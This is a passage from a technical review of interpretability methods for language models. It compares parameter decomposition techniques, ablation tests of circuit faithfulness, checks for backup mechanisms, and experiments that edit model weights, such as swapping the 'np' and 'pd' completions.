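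The matrix with rows (3, 2) and (6, 2) shows how a code can settle the choice between splits. Suppose every input is a positive multiple of either a = (1, −3) or b = (1, 0), and the code has one unit for each. W turns a into (−3, 0) and b into (3, 6). The split by columns needs both of its parts to produce (−3, 0), so it has a high loss. In the original split, the part that reads along (0, 1) and writes along (1, 0) produces it alone.

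But other parts would fit these inputs equally well. A part that reads along (−3, 0) and writes along (1, 0) also turns a into (−3, 0). The part for b could read along (1, 0) and write along (3, 6). Each part would give the right output for its own input, but their sum is a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (6, 0) instead of W. These alternatives fail if some inputs contain a and b together in varying amounts. Both parts are then on, so neither can respond to the other's feature, and only the original split works. Activations can therefore determine the parts, but only if features occur in varied enough combinations. Nelson and colleagues give a similar condition for stable codes.

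The solution also depends on the code. Different autoencoder runs find partly different units, and ASPD may inherit that instability. Where the encoder reads from the model matters too. Cao and colleagues found that encoding the matrix's own input could leave many parts almost unused, so they encoded the residual stream, which carries more information. They assume that if the matrix ignores a feature, the matching part will be small. They didn't test whether different runs agree, so it is still unknown whether ASPD is more identifiable than VPD.

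### Tests on three larger models

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder on an MLP input matrix from GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix from Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix from Qwen-3-8B. They trained each method on two billion tokens. The table shows the scores on the odd-one-out test, where random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
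|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local loss, importance above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The cut-off of 0.1, which Bushnaq and colleagues also used, makes VPD perform as well as the transcoder on GPT-2 small. It makes little difference on the larger models, where the local loss on the matrix's own output helps more.

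This test favours ASPD, because an ASPD part is active exactly when a unit of its autoencoder is. A high score may therefore show only that the autoencoder's units are interpretable. To check how the parts affect the matrix's output, Cao and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on that output and found the feature that each part affected most. A language model then compared examples that activated the part with examples that activated the feature, giving one point for different meanings, two for unclear cases and three for similar meanings. ASPD's pairs scored 1.02 points higher than random pairs on GPT-2 small, 0.30 higher on Gemma and 0.61 higher on Qwen. VPD's margins were 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. ASPD's parts were also better suited to targeted changes to the weights.

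The results are strong evidence that ASPD finds more interpretable parts in these matrices, but weaker evidence about how well VPD could do at its best. This is because VPD usually needs new settings for each model, and its original version used the same loss weights on all three models here. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting VPD's sparsity penalty automatically during training, but this didn't help on the larger models.

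### A name-prediction circuit in the weights

GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). In 2022, Kevin Wang and others worked out which attention heads are responsible. Cao and colleagues used ASPD to look for the weights behind each step. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices together, with 6,144 parts per matrix.

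They linked a part in one layer to a part in a later one by multiplying two numbers. The first is the average amount the earlier part writes when the later part is on, counting zero when it is off. The second is the dot product of the earlier part's write direction and the later part's read direction. They also estimated each part's effect on the answer and removed some pairs of parts from the weights.

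A head in layer 3 (counting from 0) attends from the second "John" to the first. Query and key parts that respond mainly to "John" produce most of this attention, and an output part then marks the name as repeated. A second route starts in layer 4, where a head records that "went" follows a name. A head in layer 5 uses this information to attend from the second "John" to "went", through a query part that responds to names and a key part that responds to tokens that follow names. It then writes its own signal that the name has occurred before. Removing this query and key part suppressed the head's attention to "went".

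Both signals reach a head in layer 8. At the final "to", this head attends to the second "John" through a query part for prepositions and a key part that responds more strongly to repeated names. Removing this pair greatly reduced that attention. The head's output parts influence the queries of a head in layer 9, which attends to "Mary" and raises the scores of female names.

The account goes further than a list of heads because it specifies which directions in the weights connect the steps. However, the researchers used the known circuit to choose which heads and positions to examine, so the result doesn't show that ASPD would have revealed the circuit without that guidance. Some of the matching was also built in. The query, key and value matrices of a layer share one code, so parts with the same number are always on at the same positions.

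Several parts were broader than the researchers wanted. They found none specific to "Mary" in the layer 9 head, where the most influential value part responded to women in general. Gender alone distinguishes the two names in this prompt, so a prompt with two female names would be a harder test. The researchers also found many parts for tokens that follow a name. Only a few of these mattered, and the researchers don't know whether the others reflect feature splitting or finer distinctions.

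### Different requirements, different parts

A defender of VPD could reply that ASPD answers a different question, because it drops the ablation requirement. ASPD looks for parts that are in use when a particular feature is present, whether or not the model works without them at other times. Each set of requirements could have its own best solution, so the two solutions could differ without either being a failed attempt at the other.

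Cao and colleagues accept part of this argument. They believe that the ablation requirement still has important benefits, such as preventing feature splitting and producing parts that researchers can edit independently. But they aren't sure that such parts are obtainable in practice. Adding an ablation loss to their transcoder lowered its odd-one-out score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. The loss was simplified to use only random ablations, so the drop may reflect a poor adaptation. It may also mean that the model often can't do without the parts that are easy to recognise. Testing ASPD's parts under VPD's random and adversarial ablations would show how far making parts recognisable conflicts with making them removable.

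Some uses of a decomposition do not require a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what a network will do or allows people to change the network. For example, an engineer who wants to remove one behaviour can use any set of parts that isolates it. But a count of a model's mechanisms means little if an equally good decomposition gives a different one.

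### What a study should disclose

A successful test doesn't by itself establish that an explanation is unique. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often present a good score as if it did. Removing the query and key pair in layer 5 shows that these parts contribute to the attention. To conclude that they are the mechanism, one also has to assume that no different split of the same weights would pass the same test. Lin and Liu call such conditions identification assumptions and propose that any paper with a causal claim should:

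- state in the abstract that the claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports it
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or state what finding would count against it
- discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed

They checked ten papers and found no such section in any. Eight relied at least partly on a performance measure instead of stated assumptions. A second check of 30 papers also found none, but it adds little because the reviewers read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't show a section of the main text. The two reviewers also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts, since a causal conclusion needs its assumptions whether or not papers state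 them.

The assumptions of a VPD study would include that mechanisms add together in the weights, that the training text contains inputs that separate them, and that rank and frequency of use are reasonable measures of simplicity. An ASPD study would need to assume that the autoencoder's units correspond to what the matrix uses. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start, or on activations from another point in the model, would test this. If the parts changed substantially, the claim that they are the model's own would be weaker, although an edit that worked with the first set would still work.

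## Telling sufficient parts from a complete account

A set of parts is sufficient for a prediction if the network still makes that prediction when it runs on those parts alone. A sufficient set may leave out much of what the network does with the input, or reach the same answer by a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model that computes logical functions in a known way. Where the model takes several steps in a row, cross-layer transcoders can instead learn a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the right outputs but leaves out the steps in between.

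Researchers have to examine the parts outside a sufficient set to tell whether the set is a complete account. Ablation tests differ mainly in how they treat those parts.

### From leaving everything on to searching for damage

The most lenient test of a VPD decomposition leaves all the subcomponents fully on and removes only the leftover part Δ. A low loss shows that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights and that Δ contributes little to the network's performance. But the test doesn't use the predicted importances, so any exact split of the weights would pass, even a random one.

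A stricter test keeps only the subcomponents with an importance above zero and removes the rest. This exposes a predictor that marks needed parts as unneeded, but not pairs of parts whose effects cancel or the lookup table described earlier, in which every input has its own invented part.

Random ablation keeps a random share of each unneeded part. It exposes both faults but can miss damage that only a rare combination of ablations causes. Adversarial ablation searches for such combinations, so a decomposition passes only if it withstands the most damaging ones the search finds.

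Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well their small language model predicts new text under several kinds of mask. All rows except the first leave out Δ.

| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents and random shares of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
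| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the share of the total training computation that the original model had used when it first reached each loss. Training took 100,000 steps, so 11.8 per cent means that the needed subcomponents predict text about as well as the whole model did after 11,800 steps.

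The loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so this measure is sensitive to small differences near the end. A rise of 0.01, from 2.71 to 2.72, is equivalent to losing almost 18 per cent of the computation. Across the whole range in the table, from 2.71 to 3.02, the typical probability of the right token falls from about one in fifteen to one in twenty. The low percentages may also be slightly too high, because the learning rate was still high early in the run. A shorter run that lowered it in time would probably have reached the same loss with less computation.

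Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure, the 10 per cent mentioned earlier for a sparse autoencoder in GPT-4. VPD's 8 to 27 per cent compares well with that, because VPD masks all 24 matrices, whereas the autoencoder replaced the activations at a single layer. But the two models differ enormously in size, and the comparison assumes that both used their training computation about equally efficiently.

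In the table, random ablation gives a better loss (2.84) than keeping only the needed parts (2.94), even though it is the stricter test. The loss is better because random masks keep half of each unneeded part on average, and many of these parts evidently make small, useful contributions. Random ablation is stricter because many different combinations have to work, not because each one does more damage. The average loss can also be good even when a few combinations perform extremely badly.

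Under adversarial ablation, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after a 20-step search. Random masks gave about 0.24, although each covered only a random selection of the matrices. The text the model generated under the 20-step attack was still not complete nonsense.

### Predicting "her" with six subcomponents

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The model needs hundreds of subcomponents for a typical prompt, but many of them serve predictions at other positions. To find the ones used to predict "her", Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances for this prompt. Training rewarded a high probability of "her" after "lost" and penalised the number of subcomponents in use.

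They did this in two ways. The simpler way used the new importances directly as masks. The stricter way used random masks and a four-step adversarial search, as in VPD's own training.

The simpler way left six subcomponents, which form two pathways. In one, an input and an output subcomponent of the first MLP layer respond to "princess". The output subcomponent is active on female names and text about women, but also in some unrelated contexts, such as scientific ones. A value subcomponent and an attention output subcomponent in the fourth block then carry the information to "lost". In the other pathway, two MLP subcomponents in the third block respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

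This account passes several checks. With only the six subcomponents on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". When the researchers removed the attention output subcomponent from the original model, its top prediction changed to "his", so this subcomponent matters in the full model too.

Adversarial ablation of everything else gives a very different result:

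| Subcomponents kept | Only these on | Random shares of the rest | Adversarial shares of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The 150 subcomponents in the second row come from the stricter search. A search that used random but not adversarial masks kept only 14, and the probability of "her" again fell below 0.0005 under attack.

The six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the original model does, which suggests that they don't fully account for its prediction. The model gives other tokens a combined probability of 0.414, so some of its parts must support those tokens. A complete account would include those parts and the parts that counteract them, but the six subcomponents include neither.

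A simplified calculation shows how this can produce all three probabilities. It treats the other tokens as a single rival and assumes that the six subcomponents give "her" a lead of 2.15 in score, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 0.90. If some of the model's other parts add 10 to the rival's score and others subtract 8.2 from it, the lead with all parts active is 2.15 − 10 + 8.2 = 0.35, for a probability of about 0.59. Removing only the parts that lower the rival's score changes the lead to −7.85, and the probability falls to about 0.0004. The actual numbers inside the model are unknown, but Bushnaq and colleagues similarly explain that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but fail to suppress the pathways that lead to other words.

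The training objective encouraged this by rewarding a high probability of "her" instead of a match with the original 0.586. Deleting any part that made another word more likely therefore improved the score. VPD's main training compares the full set of probabilities, so it would penalise such a change.

The larger set is more credible but still incomplete. It too overshoots 0.586, giving a probability of 1.000 when only its own subcomponents are on, and it falls well short under attack, at 0.443. The attack took only four steps, although large ones, and a longer search might do more damage. But the search could tune its masks to a single prompt, so some of the 150 subcomponents may be there to withstand a finely tuned attack, not because the model relies on them much.

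The researchers got similar results for "The prince lost", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The stricter search kept 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the other prompt at the same positions. Under attack, the probability of "his" was 0.383. The simpler search again found six subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess prompt on those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that "his" is the default unless the text contradicts it. A small set can therefore give useful clues about what a model does, as long as it isn't mistaken for a complete account.

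### What masks alone can miss

The earlier bracket prompt, "< u , v", shows more directly how masks can mislead. The stricter search kept 158 subcomponents for predicting ">", which has a probability of 0.547 in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the second block's attention output subcomponents at "v" in three settings:

- In the original model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015.
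- In the set of 158 with adversarial masks on everything else, it fell to 0.021.
- In the set of 158 with everything else off, it stayed at about 1.000.

A researcher who used only the last setting would conclude that attention in the second block is irrelevant to closing the bracket, even though the original model's prediction depends on that attention.

Many studies of circuits, meaning the parts of a network behind a particular behaviour, search for a small set of parts that performs a task when everything else is off. Some train masks to find this set and then use the same masks as the ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of this literature has the same problem as their set of six. They tested only a few prompts on one small model, so they have not shown how often it occurs elsewhere. But the cause is not specific to VPD, because any search that can improve its score by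 deleting competitors of the right answer can find a set that is both too small and too accurate.

A simple first check for such studies is therefore to compare the circuit's performance with the original model's. If the circuit performs better, it probably lacks something the model uses. It may also lack something if it performs equally well, because the effects of leaving out helpful and harmful parts can cancel out.

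### How much robustness to demand

VPD's decomposition fails when the adversarial search runs longer. The table shows results for a batch of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps and above, the masked model does much worse than that because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. The search can cause this by changing only Δ and subcomponents that VPD marks as at least partly unneeded.

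Whether this is a serious failure depends on how robust a decomposition should be. If researchers require too little robustness, they will accept spurious parts, such as those in the lookup table. Explanations of single inputs then can't be combined into broader ones, and removing a part to edit one behaviour may damage others. But too strict a requirement would lead them to reject good decompositions, because an unrestricted search can make normally harmless interference from superposition add up.

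The evaluation limits this by making the search use the same mask for every text in the batch. In the earlier example with 200 small effects, a search on a single input could shift a score by 10. If the signs of the effects are unrelated across 128 texts, the best shared mask shifts the average score by only about 0.7, because it can remove only the parts that do slightly more harm than good over the whole batch. Such random interference therefore seems unlikely to explain a divergence of 40 across the batch. But real interference may be less random than in the example, and small errors can grow as they pass through the four blocks.

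Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible, though they don't regard complete robustness as a goal. Training against attacks already helps. In an otherwise identical run without the adversarial loss, the model's predictions were much worse when the masks kept only a small share of each unneeded part. The researchers call their current search method relatively primitive and expect a better one to improve training.

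They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest that researchers consider which ablations they might want to make in practice, and on which inputs. If a decomposition is robust in those cases, a failure under some other combination of ablations may not matter. A failure on only a few inputs may not matter either, as long as an edited model behaves as expected on nearly all the rest.

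Joining explanations is one such use, and the relevant masks are those that switch on parts needed for other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future searches could focus on these masks. That would be a fairer test than an unrestricted search, because any failure it found would undermine something researchers want to do.

They also concede to those who want a stricter standard that unused circuits in superposition are slightly involved in the output, so a description that omits them isn't completely faithful. Such a description is much shorter, though, and correct in almost every case of interest. This trade-off suits someone who wants to understand typical behaviour or make an edit. It is less suitable for someone who needs a guarantee about rare cases, which a few exceptions can defeat.

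### Backup mechanisms

A decomposition could be fully robust to ablation and still give an incomplete account, because of the duplicate mechanisms described earlier. The duplicate marked as needed always stays on, so ablating the other never changes the output. The decomposition therefore passes the ablation test even though the backup is missing from its account.

Suppose two mechanisms each add 10 to the score of the right token, and its only rival has a score of 0. With both on, the softmax gives the right token a probability of almost exactly 1. With one on, the probability is still 0.99995. Removing both lowers it to 0.5. Someone who tried to erase this knowledge by removing only the mechanism marked as needed would barely change the probability.

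Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that no current parameter decomposition method solves this problem. They think it may be worse in targeted decomposition, where backups can end up in the catch-all part. They therefore devised a rough test that removes a subcomponent separately from the full model and from the reduced circuit, which contains only the needed subcomponents. If a hidden backup exists, the removal should do little damage in the full model and much more in the circuit. In the example, removing the first mechanism gives a KL divergence of about 0.00005 in the full model and 0.69 in the circuit.

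To check that the test works, they built a small model with deliberate backups. The model receives a number from 1 to 15 and an equals sign, and has to repeat the number. During training, they randomly switched off each of its two attention layers 40 per cent of the time, but never both at once, so each layer learned to copy the number on its own. A decomposition of this model missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test flagged many of the ones the decomposition found as having a hidden backup.

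They then applied the test to two of their targeted decompositions. They found no sign of missing backups for the numpy and pandas prompts in the 12-block model, but some for CSS in the 4-block model. They call this evidence preliminary because the test can assess only a small fraction of subcomponents. It works only when removing a subcomponent measurably harms the circuit's performance and the full model compensates almost completely. On the numpy prompt, many removals did more damage in the full model than in the circuit, which makes the comparison uninformative. Finding no sign of missing backups therefore doesn't rule them out.

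### Freezing activations at their average

The same questions arise in circuit studies outside parameter decomposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. Their circuits consist of very small units, such as individual neurons and attention-head channels.

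For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes each unit, penalizing task errors and the number of units kept. Deleting a unit meant freezing its activation at its average over the training data (mean ablation). They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The quotation-mark circuit needed only 12 units with 9 connections between them.

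Mean ablation avoids a problem with setting activations to zero. If a neuron's value is always near 5, later layers may rely on that constant, and setting it to zero would do damage unrelated to the information the neuron carries. But mean ablation, like the test that keeps only VPD's needed parts, checks a single combination, in which everything outside the circuit is frozen at once. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final scores to correct its confidence, and were unsure whether this step was justified in general.

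They compare their method with causal scrubbing, a stricter standard that Chan and others proposed in 2022. Causal scrubbing requires that:

- if an explanation treats two values of a unit as having the same meaning, swapping one for the other does not affect performance
- if an explanation treats a unit as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on the training data does not affect performance

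Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second requirement. Suppose two units outside the circuit have values 4 and −4 on half of the inputs and −4 and 4 on the other half, and a later layer adds them, always getting 0. Mean ablation fixes each unit at its average, which is also 0, so the sum doesn't change and the pair passes. Causal scrubbing gives each unit its value from a separately chosen random input. The sum is then 8 or −8 half of the time, so the pair fails.

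Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks, and in early experiments the second was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They still argue that mean ablation loses little. Freezing units may push the model into unusual states, but they expect this to harm performance much more often than it helps.

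That expectation is reasonable for units chosen at random, but less so when training chooses which units to freeze, because training selects for cases where freezing helps. The six subcomponents for "her" were found by this kind of training. Gao and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because one mask has to work at every position in every prompt of a task, whereas the "her" masks had to work for only one prompt.

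They also ran the reverse test, ablating each circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. A model with a complete backup would continue to perform well, so this test can reveal such a backup, while adversarial ablation cannot. But the test doesn't show that a circuit is complete, since removing one essential part can be enough to ruin performance on a task. For example, removing a single subcomponent made the princess model prefer "his", but the six-part account that contained it was far from complete.

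Gao and colleagues consider mean ablation better than activation patching, another common method, which replaces a unit's activation with its value on a paired prompt. In one of their tasks, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never changes the units that carry the name. These units therefore appear irrelevant, although the model uses the name to look up the variable's type. Activation patching gave good scores more easily in early experiments, but its circuits left out parts like these.

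A later replication adds to the doubts about masking. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect how the models perform the tasks. Even when a network is trained to have small, readable circuits, researchers still need to test the parts outside them.

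## Predicting what happens when a component is changed

Ablation tests closely resemble VPD's training, since both remove parts and compare outputs. An edit can go further by making a part do something new. If a part detects a certain property of the input and passes it on along its write direction, changing that direction should change the model's behaviour when the property is present and leave its other behaviour unchanged. Researchers can state this prediction before they make the edit, and the result can show that it was wrong.

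Replacing a part's write direction departs further from VPD's training than deleting the part does. VPD trains its parts to be removable on inputs that don't need them, which partly explains why a deletion may have few side effects, but training never replaces a write direction. A new write direction could cause side effects even where removing the part would be harmless, because later layers may be unaffected by what the part normally writes but respond to what it writes after the edit.

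### Making every emoticon look surprised

In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, six subcomponents in the third block's MLP output matrix respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and "=)", but little or not at all to the same characters elsewhere. The researchers picked one of the six and tried to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", as in ":o". They replaced the subcomponent's write direction u with the direction that raises the score of "o":

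W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ

Here û is the unembedding direction for "o", rescaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula replaces uvᵀ with −αûvᵀ. The minus sign is needed because v·x is negative when this subcomponent detects an emoticon. If v·x is −2 and α is 3, the new part adds 6û to the residual stream.

They measured side effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models. They computed it over the 20 tokens on either side of each position where the subcomponent was causally important, and over every position in general text where it was not. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common fine-tuning method that learns a low-rank matrix and adds it to the existing weights. The training objective rewarded predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to the surrounding predictions.

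Adapters trained on 10 examples achieved a better trade-off than the manual edit when measured on the surrounding tokens, but a worse one on general text. With 947 examples, the adapters did better on both. The manual edit needed no training of its own, but the decomposition had already used billions of tokens. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find training examples for them.

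Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, choosing emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. They conclude that VPD shows some promise for editing when labelled examples are scarce or when people need to understand the edit. In its summary of the same work, Goodfire goes further and says that such precise edits demonstrate that VPD identifies "real computational machinery".

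### Turning off German

Bushnaq (2026), in *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German by changing only the size of existing subcomponents. He started with 16 that seemed related to German. The edit often damaged French, Spanish and Italian too, because he had mistakenly set the training to protect only English. Most of the 16 had labels about foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone, so he repeated the experiment with just that subcomponent, training a single number to multiply it by.

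The best solutions made this number negative, which reverses the subcomponent's effect. The model's German predictions became no better than random guessing over its vocabulary, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. This required four German tokens of training data, compared with 32 for LoRA adapters, although the decomposition and its labels had already used German text.

The model's French and Spanish were almost unaffected, even though nothing in the training protected them. A LoRA adapter restricted to the same matrix still damaged both, so the choice of matrix doesn't explain the result. But the model's Italian got worse, which was unexpected given the subcomponent's label. A closer look at the texts that activate the subcomponent suggested that the label was wrong and that the subcomponent doesn't respond only to German.

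### Swapping two completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey edited a larger model, with 12 blocks and 85 million weights outside the embedding. Their targeted decomposition, which searches only for the parts a model uses on chosen prompts, found 248 subcomponents for "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". When they removed these one at a time, some removals affected only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and some both. Some of the subcomponents that affected both had general roles, such as being active at the beginning of every line.

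Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion ("np" or "pd"). On general text, the edited model's predictions stayed within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the original's. The rest of the model was still in place, so the erasure suggests that the remaining parts could not fully produce either completion without the removed subcomponents.

The researchers also ran a naive decomposition on the two prompts alone. Like the targeted decomposition, it correctly reproduced the model's output on those prompts, but removing its subcomponents severely disrupted the model's output on other text. The difference between the two decompositions therefore appeared when the researchers edited the model, not when they tested reconstruction on the prompts. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the targeted decomposition had trained on general text.

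Next, they tried to make each prompt produce the other's answer. They chose two pairs of subcomponents in block 9, each with one member specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. One pair was in the attention layer's value matrix and copied information from the library's name to the final token. The other was in the MLP output matrix. Within each pair, they kept the read directions and swapped the write directions, rescaling them to account for how strongly each subcomponent responds. For example, if the numpy subcomponent has write direction u₁ and reads 4 on its prompt, and the pandas subcomponent has write direction u₂ and reads 2 on its own, they originally write 4u₁ and 2u₂. After the swap, their write directions are ½u₂ and 2u₁, so they write 2u₂ and 4u₁.

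The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including within ordinary code. The KL divergence from the original model was below 0.1 on most tokens of general text, and also at positions where the original predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. This limit is ten times looser than the one for erasure, but the prediction was also more demanding, because many kinds of damage can destroy a completion and few would replace it with one particular alternative. Vigouroux and Sharkey consider the swap a stricter test of mechanistic faithfulness than erasure, because their method doesn't explicitly train for it.

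### Deleting parts in larger models

Cao and colleagues tested edits on the same matrices from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B that they had used to compare the interpretability of parts found by different methods. They had trained a separate autoencoder on each matrix's output. They picked random features from these autoencoders, estimated which parts of the matrix affected each feature most, and subtracted 1 to 50 of those parts from the matrix.

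To measure how specific an edit was, they calculated the target feature's share of the total change across all features. They then divided this share by the share they got from subtracting the same number of randomly chosen parts. A ratio of 1 means choosing the parts by their estimated effect was no better than choosing them at random. The table gives the ratio for edits aimed at one feature, with the target's share in brackets.

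| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 (4.0%) | 2.7 (1.3%) | 6.7 (5.3%) |
| Transcoder | 3.0 (4.9%) | 4.3 (1.2%) | 2.5 (5.0%) |
| VPD | 0.9 (1.7%) | 0.5 (0.4%) | 0.9 (2.0%) |

When the edits aimed at several features at once, ASPD's ratio on Qwen rose to 11.1, while VPD's was 0.8. ASPD's parts are therefore better suited to this kind of edit than VPD's, at least in these matrices. However, in ASPD's best single-feature result, about 95 per cent of the change fell on features other than the target, although it was spread over tens of thousands of them. ASPD's lead over the transcoder on Qwen comes mostly from the random baseline. The target's share of the change was nearly the same for both methods, but random transcoder parts affected the target more than random ASPD parts did.

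The scores cover only positions where a target feature was active, and they measure changes in the matrix's output, not in the model's predictions. They therefore don't show how much the edits would disrupt unrelated text.

The transcoder's good results also show that such an edit may reveal little about the original weights. A transcoder learns its own weights, yet subtracting its parts from the model's matrix worked about as well as subtracting ASPD's parts on GPT-2 small, and better on Gemma as measured by the ratio. For an input x, subtracting uvᵀ from a matrix adds −(v·x)u to its output, which can weaken a feature even if the model doesn't produce the feature through that part.

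### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Researchers often test whether a model stores something in a particular place by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the place is necessary for the behaviour or the best one to edit.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can succeed by changing a direction that only correlates with the target property. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompts about Paris and −1 on prompts about Rome, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but would push the answer towards Paris if it rose. Copying the value along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from a Paris prompt into a Rome prompt changes the Rome activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer moves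 towards Paris, although neither coordinate normally carries information about the city to the output. Copying the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 XL. Copying the value along one of them could change a fact the model recalled, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The effect disappeared when they removed the component that later weights ignore, and copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

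They also connected this to ROME, a method that edits facts by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, changing the activations along a single direction had nearly the same effect as a ROME edit. That effect, too, depended almost entirely on a component of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero. This may explain why ROME can work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

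The emoticon edit is also a rank-one change to an MLP output matrix. The researchers supplied the new write direction themselves, so the edit mainly tests whether the read direction detects emoticons. Any direction that tracks emoticons in the neurons' activations could pass this test, even if the network doesn't use it. The numpy swap is harder to explain this way because both the read and the write directions came from the decomposition, whose subcomponents also had to reproduce the model's output when everything else was adversarially ablated.

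An edit with many trainable numbers is even weaker evidence. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative, and worked much better than the same kind of edits to random heads. But when they trained the edits, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Editing a single head was also that effective for five of 24 heads chosen at random.

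This objection is weaker against the numpy swap, which involved no further training. But Wang and Veitch also suggest that the simple edits may have been misleading because the researchers used the same activations to choose the heads and to design the edits, which could have favoured the selected heads. The emoticon test has a similar overlap. It measures the probability of "o" only where the chosen subcomponent is active, so it would miss any emoticons that the subcomponent fails to detect.

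A larger effect is not necessarily better evidence either. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) took a small language model that judged a film review and copied part or all of its state from another input. Copying one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole state moves the answer by 1 and the learned direction moves it by 3, the remaining directions must move it by about −2.

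Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by training the direction to match the full effect of changing the input instead of training it to produce ever larger effects. Similarly, raising α in the emoticon edit can make "o" more likely without providing more evidence about the original subcomponent.

### What a stronger test would need

Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised strings are easy to edit. To change "import numpy as np", an edit only has to detect one word and make another more likely. Facts about the world are harder to edit because they appear in many wordings and have consequences for other facts. Makelov and colleagues note that editing a single fact often fails to change related facts as it should. A harder test of a decomposition would therefore be to predict which related answers an edit should change and which it should leave unchanged.

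Researchers would also need to specify the edit, the expected result and the acceptable side effects in advance. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose their two pairs beforehand and tried no others, which makes the swap more convincing. But two pairs are a small sample, and both were picked because they looked promising. Cao and colleagues reduced the risk of selecting favorable cases by choosing their targets at random.

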